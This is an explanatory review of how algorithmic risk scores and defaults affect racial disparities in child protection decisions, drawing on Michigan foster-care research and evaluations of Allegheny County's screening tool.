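To test the idea, Gillis and colleagues asked 1,241 online participants to guess how well people had done on a short maths test, and paid them for accurate guesses. Each participant saw up to twelve profiles giving the test-taker's age, sex and education, along with an average score for comparable people. That average covered all test-takers, those in the same age range, or those of similar age and education. In three of the six conditions, the researchers also calculated it separately for men and women.

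Women had done slightly better than men on the test overall. When participants saw the same average for both sexes, they guessed that women had done worse. When they saw separate averages, the gap in their guesses was statistically indistinguishable from zero. These results are based on 14,248 guesses, with the profiles weighted to match the real mix of test-takers.

This result had a different cause from the one in the model, though it looks similar. Participants who saw the shared average rated men and women with the same age and education about equally. But fewer of the women had a college degree, and participants misjudged how education related to performance for each sex. Showing separate averages for men and women brought the guesses closer to the real scores, but it widened the gap between men and women with matched profiles, this time in women's favour. The formula allows for this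 too, because group-specific information increases the gap in people's estimates when they believe the gap is smaller than it really is.

The researchers describe these results as preliminary, and guessing a stranger's maths score is very different from deciding whether to investigate a family. But the experiment shows that the same information can narrow a gap across the whole population and widen it among people with similar records, so the result depends on which people are compared.

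### Recommendations that change what counts as a loss

A recommendation can change a decision without changing what the official believes. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models an official for whom a mistake is worse if it goes against the algorithm's advice. A judge who releases a defendant against a recommendation to detain may face an inquiry if the defendant then commits a crime. The same release would attract less criticism if the algorithm had supported it. People also tend to feel losses more strongly than gains, and a recommendation may set the point from which they measure both.

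Applied to child protection, the model works as follows. Let U be the cost of an unneeded investigation and M the cost of closing a case in which a child is later harmed. Without a recommendation, a supervisor should investigate if the chance of harm is above U / (U + M). Now let D be the extra personal cost of closing a flagged case that goes wrong, and E the extra cost of an unneeded investigation that goes against advice to close. The thresholds become:

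After a recommendation to investigate: U / (U + M + D)

After a recommendation to close: (U + E) / (U + E + M)

If M is four times U, the supervisor's normal threshold is 20 percent. If D is five times U, the threshold for a flagged family falls to 10 percent. If E equals U, the threshold for a family with a recommendation to close rises to 33 percent. A supervisor who puts the risk at 15 percent after considering everything, including any flag, would then investigate a flagged family but close the case of a family with no recommendation.

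McLaughlin and Spiess prove that as these personal consequences become more serious, officials follow recommendations more often and make worse decisions by the agency's own standard, because they make less use of what only they know. In some situations, even the best possible recommendations lead to worse decisions than no recommendations.

The model does not distinguish between groups, but unequal decisions could still follow. If supervisors expect more blame when a flagged case goes wrong in one group, perhaps because local newspapers follow those cases more closely, D is larger for that group and the threshold is lower. Even if D is the same for everyone, the group whose borderline families get more flags will have more unneeded investigations. A group also loses more if the facts in its favour are mostly known only to the caller or the screener.

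One remedy in the paper is to give the distorting recommendation less often, and another is to withhold advice when the algorithm is unsure. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested a similar idea with 1,096 online participants, who first estimated a defendant's risk on their own. They then saw the algorithm's prediction only when a second model predicted that it was likely to help. Selective advice made the final estimates more accurate than constant advice did. False positives fell from 38 to 23 percent, but false negatives rose from 42 to 51 percent. An agency that considers false negatives worse than false positives might not want this trade-off.

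### Attention, uptake and capacity

A score can change which facts officials consider. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2020) examined whether risk scores make people concentrate on reducing risk and neglect other goals. According to McLaughlin and Spiess's summary, it showed that people may become too sensitive to risk. Suppose screeners used to close some neglect referrals because the family mainly needed food and would be frightened by an investigation. If a score makes screeners think more about risk, they may close fewer of these referrals, and the change will mostly affect the group that has more of them.

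A score can also lead people to focus on what it leaves out. Gillis and colleagues cite a child protection experiment in which social workers who received a score focused more on information the algorithm did not use. This should help when the extra information is good. But if callers who report concerns describe one group's families in more alarming language, giving more weight to those calls could make decisions less equal.

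Two groups can also get different results even when no official treats them differently. In the invented county, suppose one team follows the tool and screens in 15 percent of low-scoring referrals, while another ignores it and continues to screen in 30 percent. If the first team handles all of group A's low-scoring referrals but only 80 of group B's 600, and the second team handles the rest, the screen-in rates are 15 percent for group A and 28 percent for group B. Each team applies the same rate to both groups, so the gap comes from which team uses the tool and whose referrals it handles. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a similar finding from a court study, in which judges in whiter counties followed a tool's recommendations more often, and this contributed to a wider racial gap in jailing.

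Uptake also varies for personal reasons. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports an experiment in which concern about how they would look led people to reject accurate AI advice, even though they had no money or reputation at stake. The effect was stronger among participants from minorities. If caseworkers react the same way, offices with more minority staff may gain the least from a good score. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of the research, reports that judges in criminal courts depart from risk tools so often that the tools have had modest effects at most. When departures are this common, differences in who follows the score can affect decisions as much as differences in the scores.

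Finally, agencies have a limited number of investigators. De-Arteaga and colleagues list resources among the legitimate reasons for a worker to depart from a score. In the example, raising the response to high scores from 80 to 90 percent requires 20 more investigations across the two groups. If the county cannot hire anyone, staff must drop 20 other investigations, and the score does not determine which ones. Shortages can also differ between offices. Two offices might each receive 600 low-scoring referrals, but after handling the more serious cases, one can investigate 90 of them and the other 168. If the first office serves group A and the second serves group B, the county again has the rates in the table.

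### How the same mechanisms can narrow a gap

All these mechanisms can also narrow a gap. If the invented county had started with response rates of 15 and 28 percent for low scores, and the tool had led staff to screen in 20 percent of both groups, the gap would have closed. A tool's effect on equality therefore depends partly on how unequal decisions were before it was introduced, and a study cannot measure that effect without this baseline.

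Overrides narrow a gap when they offset a difference in the scores, so that the two sums in the earlier formula have opposite signs. *Ghosting the Machine* cites research in which call screeners in Pennsylvania looked at each case as a whole and reduced the racial gap that the algorithm alone would have produced. *Better Together?* (2025), a later paper on the child protection experiment mentioned above, found that when deciding which reports to investigate, staff who had the score produced smaller gaps between groups than staff without it, and smaller gaps than the researchers calculated for the algorithm alone, although some of these estimates were imprecise.

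The design of the advice can also help reduce bias. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people without legal training to grant or deny parole to fictional candidates. They used the same criminal histories for Black and white men and women, so that any difference in treatment would come from the participants. Each participant decided some cases alone, some with AI recommendations, and some with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's possible ethnic bias. Participants showed significantly less ethnic and sex bias with the charts than when they decided alone, but the charts added only a marginal improvement over the recommendations.

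This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the researchers had balanced the recommendations in advance and generated the bias charts at random instead of measuring a real model. An agency with a skewed score would start from a worse position.

Defaults can also narrow gaps caused by staff discretion. Suppose supervisors used to close high-scoring cases more readily for group A than for group B. A rule that makes such closures difficult for everyone would bring the two groups' closure rates closer together. But if the gap comes from the scores themselves, the same rule makes it harder for supervisors to correct the gap.

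## How can equal decisions still lead to unequal results?

Even if a county fixes uneven screening, so that its staff investigate the same share of referrals from two groups, the groups may still fare differently. Officials make more decisions after screening, an investigation helps some families more than others, and the records of all these decisions go into the next risk score.

### Small gaps multiply

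A hypothetical county makes three decisions in a row about 10,000 referrals from each group, with one child per referral. At each step, officials act slightly more often against group B than against group A. The percentages in brackets are shares of the cases that reached that step.

| | Group A | Group B | B compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screened in | 4,000 (40%) | 4,400 (44%) | 10% more |
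| Case opened | 1,200 (30%) | 1,452 (33%) | 21% more |
| Child removed from home | 240 (20%) | 319 (22%) | 33% more |

The chance of removal is the product of the three rates, so the gaps between the groups also multiply, and 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 is about 1.33. Courts remove 2.4 percent of the children in group A and 3.2 percent in group B, although no single office treats the groups very differently. If the county made screening equal at 40 percent and changed nothing else, group B's removal rate would fall to 2.9 percent, still 21 percent above group A's.

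Gaps at different stages can also cancel out. If staff screened in 50 percent of group B but opened cases for only 24 percent of those families, they would open cases for 12 percent of the referrals in both groups. If removal rates were equal after that, an auditor who looked only at removals would find nothing wrong, even though 1,000 more families in group B would have gone through an investigation.

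*End-to-end Auditing of Decision Pipelines* (Laufer, Pierson and Garg, 2022) examines more than 100,000 requests from New York City residents for work on hazardous street trees. At the same predicted risk, the parks department was more likely to inspect trees in poorer neighbourhoods. But after inspectors had rated the danger, the department was more likely to order and complete work in richer ones. These results are preliminary, but an audit of inspections alone would have given the wrong idea of who benefited.

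### Comparing children in equal danger

The example assumed that both groups had equal need, but analysts of real cases cannot assume this. They often adjust for poverty and other family traits instead. But if an agency watches poor families more closely, and Black families are more often poor, the adjustment hides some of the unequal treatment.

Measures of unwarranted disparity avoid this by comparing children with the same underlying need. Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2023), in *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems*, estimated it for foster care in Michigan. They treated a child as having potential for future maltreatment if the child, left at home, would face another investigation within six months. Let Y* be 1 for these children and 0 for the rest. The researchers measured two gaps:

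Gap₁ = P(placed | Black, Y* = 1) − P(placed | white, Y* = 1)

Gap₀ = P(placed | Black, Y* = 0) − P(placed | white, Y* = 0)

The overall disparity is the average of the two, weighted by how common each kind of child is. About 14 percent of the children had Y* = 1.

The selective labels problem arises again here, because nobody can observe Y* for a child in foster care. As in the bail studies, researchers can use near-random assignment to work around it. The state hotline sends each call to the available screener who has waited longest, so screeners on the same shift get a nearly random mix of calls. Local offices mostly assign investigations in rotation.

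Some screeners' calls almost never lead to foster care, so the rate of new investigations among the children in those calls is close to what the rate for all children would be if none were placed. The researchers fitted a line through the rates for 162 screeners and extended it to an imaginary screener whose calls never lead to placement. This gave a rate of 12.9 percent for Black children and 14.1 percent for white children. The same method, applied to 814 investigators, gave 15.5 and 17.5 percent among children already under investigation.

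With these rates, the rest is arithmetic. For each race:

P(screened in | Y* = 1) = 1 − P(screened out and Y* = 1) / P(Y* = 1)

The numerator comes from state records, and the denominator is the estimated rate. The analysis covered 206,570 calls from 2017 to 2019 and 244,576 investigations from 2008 to 2019. It left out sexual abuse cases and repeat reports within a year, because offices do not assign these at random.

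### How much of the gap comes from screeners?

The table shows how many percentage points higher the rate was for Black children than for white children with the same potential for maltreatment.

| | All children | Would face another investigation | Would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screened in, out of all calls | 5.0 | 3.8 | 5.2 |
| Placed in foster care, out of investigated children | 1.7 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
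| Placed in foster care, out of all calls | 1.1 | 4.0 | 0.5 |

Only 2 percent of all calls ended in foster care, so a gap of 1.1 points is large. Baron and colleagues express it as calls about Black children being 55 percent more likely to end in placement. (They divide the gap by the average placement rate, not by the rate for white children.)

To divide this gap between screeners and investigators, let s be the share of calls screened in and d the share of investigated children placed in foster care. For Black (B) and white (W) children with the same Y*:

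s_B·d_B − s_W·d_W = (s_B − s_W)·d_W + (d_B − d_W)·s_B

The first term on the right is the screeners' part and the second is the investigators'. Multiplying the screeners' gap by d_B and the investigators' gap by s_W would be just as valid. Screeners account for 13 percent of the placement gap in one version and 19 percent in the other, and investigators account for the rest.

The screeners' share is small because most investigations do not end in placement. But at equal risk, screeners still imposed an investigation on Black families in 5 more of every 100 calls.

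In a February 2024 draft of *Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2024), the same team also simulated the effect of equalizing investigators' decisions. An algorithm that lowered the risk threshold for placing white children by about 4 percent removed the racial gap in investigators' decisions. But a gap remained among all calls, because screeners had already sent investigators a larger share of the calls about Black children. Removing that gap too required lowering the threshold for white children by another 2 percent.

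The Michigan estimates depend heavily on using a new investigation as the stand-in for maltreatment. An investigation requires someone to report the family and a screener to pass the report on. If people report Black families more readily, Black children left at home will look more at risk than they are, and the true gap will be larger than the estimate. The researchers got similar results when they counted only confirmed maltreatment or later foster care, but these are also official decisions.

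The method also assumes that investigators affect the chance of a new investigation only by placing a child. Without that assumption, the researchers could still put the investigators' gap between 0.9 and 1.5 points. Errors in recording race probably make the estimates too low. A later version of the race-measurement paper reported that investigators misclassified 8 to 9 percent of Black and white children. The earlier draft estimated that such errors hid about 24 percent of the disparity in placement decisions.

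The pattern also appears outside Michigan. In *Unwarranted Racial Disparity in U.S. Foster Care Placement* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2024), members of the team used national records, which do not identify individual investigators, so they calculated a range for the disparity. At one end, they assumed that children placed in foster care would, if left at home, have faced new investigations as often as the children who stayed home. At the other end, they assumed that all of them would have. The range is narrow because agencies place only 6.2 percent of investigated children. The resulting disparity was 42 percent larger than the usual estimates that adjust for family traits.

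### The same intervention can help one group more

Equal decisions at every step do not guarantee equal benefit. Suppose staff investigate 400 families in each of two groups. The fear and disruption of each investigation count as a harm of 1, and real help, such as drug treatment, counts as a benefit of 5. If 30 percent of the investigated families in group A get help, the group's net gain is 400 × (0.30 × 5 − 1) = 200. If only 15 percent get help in group B, perhaps because the nearest clinic is too far away, that group has a net loss of 100.

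Families who are offered help often don't take it up or don't complete it. In Michigan, investigators recommended services for a family without removing the child in 6.8 percent of investigations. Baron and colleagues report that typically only 5 to 10 percent of families took up one common parenting programme, and 1 to 2 percent completed it. With so few families taking part, a small difference in access could determine which group benefits.

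The same intervention can affect people differently. In *The Causal Impact of Removing Children from Abusive and Neglectful Homes*, Bald, Chyn and colleagues (2019) studied children investigated before age 6. They used differences in how readily investigators removed children to estimate the effects of removal. Removal raised girls' test scores and made them less likely to repeat a grade, but had no detectable effect on boys. Differences in foster placements or schools did not seem to explain this. An agency that removed girls and boys at the same rate would therefore have helped the girls more, at least at school.

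An investigation can also help and harm the same family. *Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being* (Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey, 2025) compared children just above and just below the cut-off for an automatic recommendation to investigate. Those just above it had fewer injuries and more preventive health care in the next two months, and the effects were similar across races. But investigations also made a parent more likely to go to jail, a harm that a count of investigations, or even of injuries, would miss.

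### Decisions become training records

Agencies build risk scores from records of their own past decisions. *Algorithmic Justice in Child Protection* (Keddell, 2019) argues, as its main objection to these tools, that the records show which families people reported, and much abuse is never reported to an agency. A model trained on them can learn who attracts official attention as well as who is in danger.

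Suppose there are 1,000 families in each of two groups, and 100 in each group have a child in danger. In the past, staff investigated 80 of those 100 in both groups. They also investigated 200 safe families in group A and 380 in group B. If a developer now uses past investigations to predict danger, the records look like this:

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families with a past investigation | 280 | 460 | 740 |
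| Of these, families with a child in danger | 80 (29%) | 80 (17%) | 160 (22%) |

A model that ignores group would give every family with a past investigation a risk of 22 percent, which is too high for group B and too low for group A. This higher score would apply to 46 percent of families in group B but 28 percent of those in group A. If staff treated everyone with that score alike, they would investigate group B more often and create more records for the next version of the model.

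Allegheny County's model uses earlier referrals as inputs, so they can affect later predictions, although the model does not treat an uninvestigated family as safe. How much this feedback matters depends on how much weight the model gives earlier referrals and how often the developers retrain it.

Dropping the model would not solve the problem, because caseworkers read the same files. In a Yale Law Journal article on criminal justice, Mayson argues that any prediction, whether by a person or an algorithm, carries past inequality into the future. Keddell accepts that many of the criticisms also apply to human decisions but argues that the problems are harder to describe once they are inside an algorithm.

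### Poverty, reporting or bias?

Researchers disagree about why child protection agencies deal with Black families much more often than with white families. By age 18, 53 percent of Black children and 28 percent of white children in the United States have experienced an investigation, and 10 percent and 5 percent, respectively, have spent time in foster care. Both ratios are close to two to one, which suggests that most of the population-wide gap in foster care arises before anyone decides on placement.

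Jones Harden and Berger (2025), in *Poverty and Child Neglect*, a review for the Bipartisan Policy Center, conclude that the main cause of racial gaps in child protection is poverty and the risks that go with it, such as drug use, mental illness and bad neighbourhoods. Racial gaps in poverty are at least as large as those in child protection, and adjusting for such factors shrinks, removes or even reverses the gaps in child protection. The review finds no good causal evidence that biased reporting is a main driver. It also argues that bias does not drive caseworkers' decisions, because their ratings of risk do not differ by race once studies account for risk factors.

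There is good evidence that money itself affects referrals. *Effects of Universal and Unconditional Cash Transfers on Child Abuse and Neglect*, by Bullinger, Packham and Raissian, used variation in Alaska's yearly payment to residents. An extra $1,000 in the first few months of a child's life cut the chance of a referral by age three by 2 percentage points, or 10 percent. However, this does not show how much of the racial gap comes from poverty, or whether the money changed parents' behavior or only how they looked to people who might report them.

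There is also evidence of bias in reporting. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite several studies in which doctors were more likely to report possible abuse if the child was Black and more likely to overlook it if the child was white. *Child Welfare Involvement and Intergenerational Poverty*, by Thomas, Berger, Jones Harden and colleagues, cites evidence of racial bias among people working in the child welfare system, as well as the effects of poverty.

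Much of the disagreement comes from looking at different steps in the process. The Michigan study starts when someone calls the hotline, so it cannot explain why people report Black families more often. Poverty could explain much of that gap in reporting even if officials then treat the reported families unequally.

The two sides do conflict on decisions after the call, and the Michigan evidence is stronger. The studies behind the review's conclusion adjust for risk factors, which can hide unequal treatment. Similar removal rates can hide it too. In *The Push for Racial Equity in Child Welfare*, Baron, Goldstein and Ryan (2023) found that in most foster care systems, investigators remove similar shares of the Black and white children they investigate. But these groups may not be in equal danger. In Michigan, the investigated white children were more likely to face another investigation, so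 equal removal rates would still have left an unwarranted disparity.

The gap also depended on the investigator's race. Among children who would face another investigation, white investigators placed Black children 8.4 percentage points more often than white children, while Black investigators placed Black children 5.7 points less often. Poverty cannot easily explain this difference, because the investigators received similar cases. Most investigators in Michigan are white, so the overall gap disadvantages Black families.

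None of this shows how much of the gap in reports reflects real differences in danger. Jones Harden and Berger note that existing data cannot give reliable rates of actual neglect for any racial group.

### Less intrusion or less protection?

If an agency investigates fewer Black families, it may be leaving safe families alone or leaving children in danger. Advocates tend to stress one possibility or the other. In *Pete Buttigieg's Darkest Hours Reveal a Hidden Reality of Child Welfare Investigations*, Children's Rights argues that investigations have become the government's default response to poverty, even when a family only lacks resources. In *The Radical Push to Dismantle Child Protective Services*, Riley and Mangual point out that more than 2,000 American children die of maltreatment each year, mostly in families already known to child welfare agencies or the police.

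The Michigan figures give some support to both views. Screeners referred more calls about Black children for investigation, even among children who would not have faced another investigation. Dropping such cases would mostly reduce intrusion. But the gap in foster care was concentrated among children who would have faced another investigation. In that group, 8.5 percent of Black children went into care, compared with 4.5 percent of white children. If foster care protects these children, the white children are getting less protection.

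Baron and colleagues favour that reading because earlier research in Michigan found that foster care improved schooling and reduced both later maltreatment and contact with the criminal justice system. The benefits were similar for Black and white children. By a rough calculation, cutting placements of Black children to match those of white children would widen the racial gap in adult convictions by 10 percent. This conclusion might not hold in a state with worse foster care, and the calculation leaves out the suffering that separation causes parents and children.

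A shrinking gap is therefore not always an improvement. Nationally, unwarranted disparity in placement fell between 2008 and 2020, mainly because agencies placed fewer of the Black children who were likely to face another investigation. According to the national study, this may have left more of them in danger.

Emanuel, Baron and colleagues (2023), writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, suggest offering Black families more services that prevent maltreatment while keeping children at home. This could reduce removals without making children less safe, but only if many more families use such services than did in Michigan.

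An agency can also narrow the racial gap in removals by investigating more cases of white children in danger. Rittenhouse and colleagues raise both possibilities for Allegheny County, where the gap narrowed after the county began using the risk score.

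## What happened when Allegheny County introduced its score?

Allegheny County gave all its call screeners the score in August 2016 without first testing it on a random share of referrals, so researchers have had to study its effect on racial gaps by comparing decisions before and after that date. Several teams have done this with overlapping records, and their main findings seem to conflict. Rittenhouse and colleagues credit the tool with narrowing the gap between Black and white families. Another team credits the workers who overrode it, and a third found no change in the gap.

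### Investigations before and after August 2016

The largest study, published by Rittenhouse and colleagues in July 2026, covers 79,725 neglect referrals from January 2010 to September 2019. The researchers left out abuse referrals and families who already had an open case. They counted a referral as Black if it listed at least one Black child, and as white if it listed a white child and no Black child. About half the referrals were Black by this definition, although Black people make up 13.5 percent of the county's population.

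Before the tool, the county screened in Black referrals 10.9 percentage points more often than white ones. Afterwards the gap was 3.3 points smaller, a drop of 31 percent. This is a difference-in-differences estimate, which in its simplest form is:

Change in gap = (Black rate after − Black rate before) − (white rate after − white rate before)

Some of the original gap came from differences in the referrals themselves, so the researchers also compared referrals with the same score and similar allegations, reporters, and numbers and ages of children. Because the tool has changed over the years, they used its third version to score all referrals from 2013 on. The gap among similar referrals had been 6.4 points and fell by 3.1, nearly half.

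Attributing the narrower gap to the tool assumes that screen-in rates for Black and white referrals would have moved in parallel without it. The yearly figures give this some support, because the gap showed no steady trend before 2016 and then dropped sharply, but the quarterly figures are much noisier.

Two of the three authors, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, built the tool under contract and still work with the county on other projects. They also disclose interests in a data analytics company. Other researchers can request the same records from the county, and some of the studies below used records from the same system.

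### Removals from home

Before the county introduced the tool, neglect referrals of Black children were 3.7 percentage points more likely than those of white children to lead to a child's removal within three months. In a simple before-and-after comparison, this gap fell by 1.9 percentage points.

That comparison could be misleading if judges or investigators became more reluctant to remove Black children for some unrelated reason. To check, the researchers used abuse referrals as a control group. The county investigates all of these whatever their score, so the tool could not have affected how it screened them:

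Effect of the tool = change in the gap for neglect referrals − change in the gap for abuse referrals

The gap for abuse referrals barely changed. The estimated effect on the gap in removals was a fall of 1.7 points, or 48 percent of the earlier gap in this smaller sample, which starts in 2015. That estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level, and its standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of about 3.5 points to no change, so the evidence is weaker for removals than for investigations.

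Only screening staff see the score, so any effect on removals must come from which families they refer for investigation. They may have referred more white children at high risk of removal, fewer Black children at high risk, or both.

### Why the change was largest among high scores

The screening gap fell by 6 points, from 9.2, among referrals that the third version would score 18 to 20, and by less at lower scores. The removal gap also fell most in that top range.

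The likely reason is the default protocol, which requires a supervisor's approval to close a high-risk referral. Until November 2018 this was the tool's only default, and it applied when a child's removal score was 18 or more. If supervisors had been quicker to close high-risk referrals of white children before 2016, the approval requirement would have changed the outcome for white families most often.

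The records fit this explanation, as screen-in rates rose mainly in the top band. Rittenhouse and colleagues also used a version of the Michigan method to estimate the unwarranted disparity in screening, comparing children who were equally likely to enter foster care within six months if left at home. The disparity fell from roughly 9 or 10 points to 6 or 7, with the largest drop among the highest scores. The match with the default is imperfect, because the researchers grouped referrals by the third version's scores, while screeners at the time mostly saw scores from earlier versions.

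The overall screening gap later widened again. The researchers do not give a cause, but the gap in the top band stayed lower through 2019, so the widening must have come from lower-scoring families or from a change in the mix of referrals. Below the cut-off, most screeners saw a number with no recommended decision. They may have paid attention to it at first and then gone back to old habits, but nobody has tested this. The county also replaced the model in November 2018, near the end of the study.

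A default can also close the gap among high-scoring families without closing the overall gap. In the following invented county, group B has more high-scoring families than group A.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referrals with a high score | 20% | 35% | |
| Before: high scores screened in | 60% | 70% | 10 |
| Before: other scores screened in | 35% | 40% | 5 |
| Before: all referrals screened in | 40% | 50.5% | 10.5 |
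| After: high scores screened in | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| After: other scores screened in | 30% | 35% | 5 |
| After: all referrals screened in | 40% | 50.8% | 10.8 |

The default makes staff treat all high-scoring families alike. But it also raises these families' chance of investigation, and more of them are in group B, so the overall gap grows slightly. In Allegheny County, where Black families also have more high scores, treating high-scoring families alike would have narrowed the overall gap, while investigating more of them would have widened it. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that the narrowing effect was stronger, at least at first.

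### Missed cases and unneeded investigations

To check that the gap had not shrunk because more children were being left in danger, Rittenhouse and colleagues counted two kinds of possible mistake. They counted a case as missed if the county closed a referral and a child on it then entered foster care within six months. They counted an investigation as unneeded if no removal followed within six months or, under a second definition, if it substantiated no allegation.

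| Share of all neglect referrals for that race | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cases | 1.50% | 1.17% | 3.02% | 2.70% |
| Investigated, no removal | 37.0% | 35.6% | 42.8% | 41.2% |
| Investigated, nothing substantiated | 21.7% | 17.8% | 24.8% | 20.2% |

The denominator for each race appears to be all its neglect referrals, including those the county closed. If it included only investigated referrals, the second row would mean that more than half of investigations ended in removal, but fewer than one in ten did within three months. These percentages therefore have a different denominator from the false negative and false positive rates defined earlier.

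After Allegheny County introduced its score, it missed 33 fewer cases per 10,000 referrals of white families and 32 fewer per 10,000 referrals of Black families. Because white families started with half the rate of missed cases, their rate fell by 22 percent, while the rate for Black families fell by only 11 percent. A Black referral had been 2.0 times as likely as a white one to be a missed case, and afterward it was 2.3 times as likely. Whether inequality grew therefore depends on the measure, since the ratio rose but the difference between the two rates stayed at 1.5 percentage points.

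The tool may not account for the whole drop in missed cases. Removals became rarer during the study. Over the whole period, 5.4 percent of neglect referrals led to a removal within three months, compared with 4.7 percent from 2015 on. When courts remove fewer children, fewer closed referrals count as missed, even if screeners decide as before. Abuse referrals cannot serve as a control because the county investigates all of them.

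Abuse referrals can serve as a control for unneeded investigations, which by both definitions became more common among abuse referrals and less common among neglect referrals. That supports the claim that screening of neglect referrals improved. However, the racial gap in investigations without a removal hardly changed, from 5.8 to 5.6 points, so Black families did not gain much more than white families in avoiding these investigations. Most of the narrowing in the screening gap therefore seems to have involved investigations that ended in removal.

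For both races, the default also raised the share of top-band referrals that were investigated without a later removal. The researchers argue that this drawback is probably worth accepting, because high-risk children may benefit from an investigation even if they stay at home, and a missed case can leave a child in serious danger. By the second definition, unneeded investigations fell in every band.

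### The independent evaluation and other changes in 2016

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services says the county chose Stanford University through competitive bidding in early 2016 to evaluate the tool. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) compared about 31,000 children referred for neglect between January 2015 and July 2016 with about 34,000 referred between December 2016 and May 2018. They left out the four months in between, when the software produced a score only if it recognised a child on the referral. That rule left many babies without a score, because they had no records of their own even when their parents had long ones.

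The evaluators judged an investigation accurate if it led to further action, such as opening a case, or if someone referred the child again within 60 days. They judged a closure accurate if nobody referred the child again within 60 days. By these measures, decisions to investigate became more accurate, but part of the improvement faded. The improvement was larger or lasted longer for white children and faded faster for Black children. Decisions to close referrals may have become slightly less accurate, mostly for children aged 4 to 6.

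The evaluation also reached a different result on who gets investigated. The share of children screened in had been falling before the tool was introduced, and the new system stopped the fall, with a larger effect for Black children. Relative to the earlier trends, then, the new system raised investigations of Black children more than those of white children. The result of Rittenhouse and colleagues points the other way, probably because they used a different baseline. The evaluators compared each group with its own recent trend, using 19 months of earlier data as the main comparison. Rittenhouse and colleagues assumed that the two groups would have moved in parallel, and most of their data go back to 2010 or 2013. If the screening gap was already shrinking by early 2016, their method overstates how much the tool narrowed it, but they report no consistent trend of that kind.

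The two studies also differ on whether the tool made screeners more consistent with each other. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found no significant change among 11 screeners who handled many referrals, although they warn that the sample was probably too small to detect one. Rittenhouse and colleagues looked only at each screener's racial gap. Among 29 screeners, these gaps varied much less after the tool arrived, and the few screeners with very large gaps moved closer to the rest.

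A bigger problem for all the before-and-after comparisons is that the county changed other rules at about the same time. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince list several:

- Screeners began to make recommendations, where previously they had mainly gathered information for supervisors.
- Staff no longer had to visit a home before closing a referral just because it listed a child aged 4 to 6. The requirement remained for younger children.
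- Staff now had to make such a visit if a family had four or more referrals in two years and no investigation.

Rittenhouse and colleagues write that, as far as they know, the timing of the tool's launch was unrelated to any other changes in screening or investigation. That is hard to reconcile with this list. Their control group does not solve the problem, because the visit rules applied only to referrals that the county could close, and it could not close abuse referrals. The rule about repeated referrals is a particular problem because families with many referrals tend to have high scores, so the rule could also have led to more investigations in the top band. It is safer to attribute the results to the whole package of changes than to the score or its default alone.

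NCCPR (2019), the blog of an advocacy group that opposes predictive models in child protection, read the 2019 evaluation less favourably. It accepted that the racial gap in opening cases had narrowed, but objected strongly to how this had happened. People who see investigations mainly as a burden, for example, will not welcome a gap that narrows because the county investigates more white families.

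Four years later, the same evaluators, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023), studied the replacement model in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* and added longer-term outcomes, such as later referrals and removals. The county's summary, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2023), reports that racial differences shrank, with "suggestive evidence" that the difference in removals had disappeared. It attributes this to the tool together with "surrounding policy and practice changes".

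### When the tool showed the wrong score

For more than a year after the launch, a technical fault caused the tool to show some wrong scores. Database queries returned zeros for nonzero inputs, so the screen might show a 12 for a family that should have had a 16. Most scores were still right or nearly right. De-Arteaga and colleagues used the fault to study whether screeners followed the score they saw or noticed when it was wrong. This was a rare opportunity, because deliberately showing screeners false scores would have been unethical.

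The researchers first established that the tool had changed decisions. Staff screened in 58 percent of children with a correct removal score of 18 or more before the tool was introduced, and 71 percent afterwards. In a longer 2022 version of the study, which counts referrals, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the rate rose from 65 to 77 percent. The screen-in rate for other referrals fell from 61 to 49 percent. The county did not have many more investigators, so staff spent more of their time on the highest-risk families.

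But staff did not simply follow the score. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in about 30 percent of those whose score was correct or too high, and almost 60 percent of those whose score was too low. Investigators then opened cases for more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, compared with 15 percent of the other investigated families in that range. Screeners had apparently recognised risk that the displayed score missed. They could look up the correct records, and many had learned the job before the tool existed.

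Staff may have been worse at spotting false alarms. The fault put a high-risk flag on a few referrals that should not have had one, and staff screened in 57 percent of these, compared with 66 percent of all flagged referrals. That suggests staff resisted some false flags. However, the 2022 version also found some signs that the flag led staff to investigate families unnecessarily. It found only 41 wrongly flagged referrals, too few to settle the matter.

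The fault also complicates the explanation based on the default. It often hid the flag on referrals that should have had one, yet staff investigated these about as often as referrals with a visible flag. If only the requirement for a supervisor's approval mattered, they should have investigated them less often. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two reasons: the displayed scores were usually still fairly high, and the tool may have made staff pay more attention to a family's history in general. The fault was not random, so it may also have affected riskier families more. The default probably mattered, but the displayed score and closer attention to family history may also have influenced decisions.

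### Overrides by race and neighbourhood income

The 2022 version of the study also examined whether staff were more willing to follow the tool for some families than others. The researchers estimated how strongly the decision to investigate depended on the score, the high-risk flag and the family's group, adjusting for allegation type, month and screener. Their data covered 23,626 referrals from January 2015 to December 2017.

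At the same score, staff were more likely to investigate referrals with a Black child than other referrals, both before and after the county introduced the tool. The tool did not significantly change this difference, and staff responded to higher scores similarly for both groups. The share of referrals screened in for investigation fell from 68 to 62 percent for those with a Black child and from 59 to 53 percent for the rest, so the gap stayed at 9 points.

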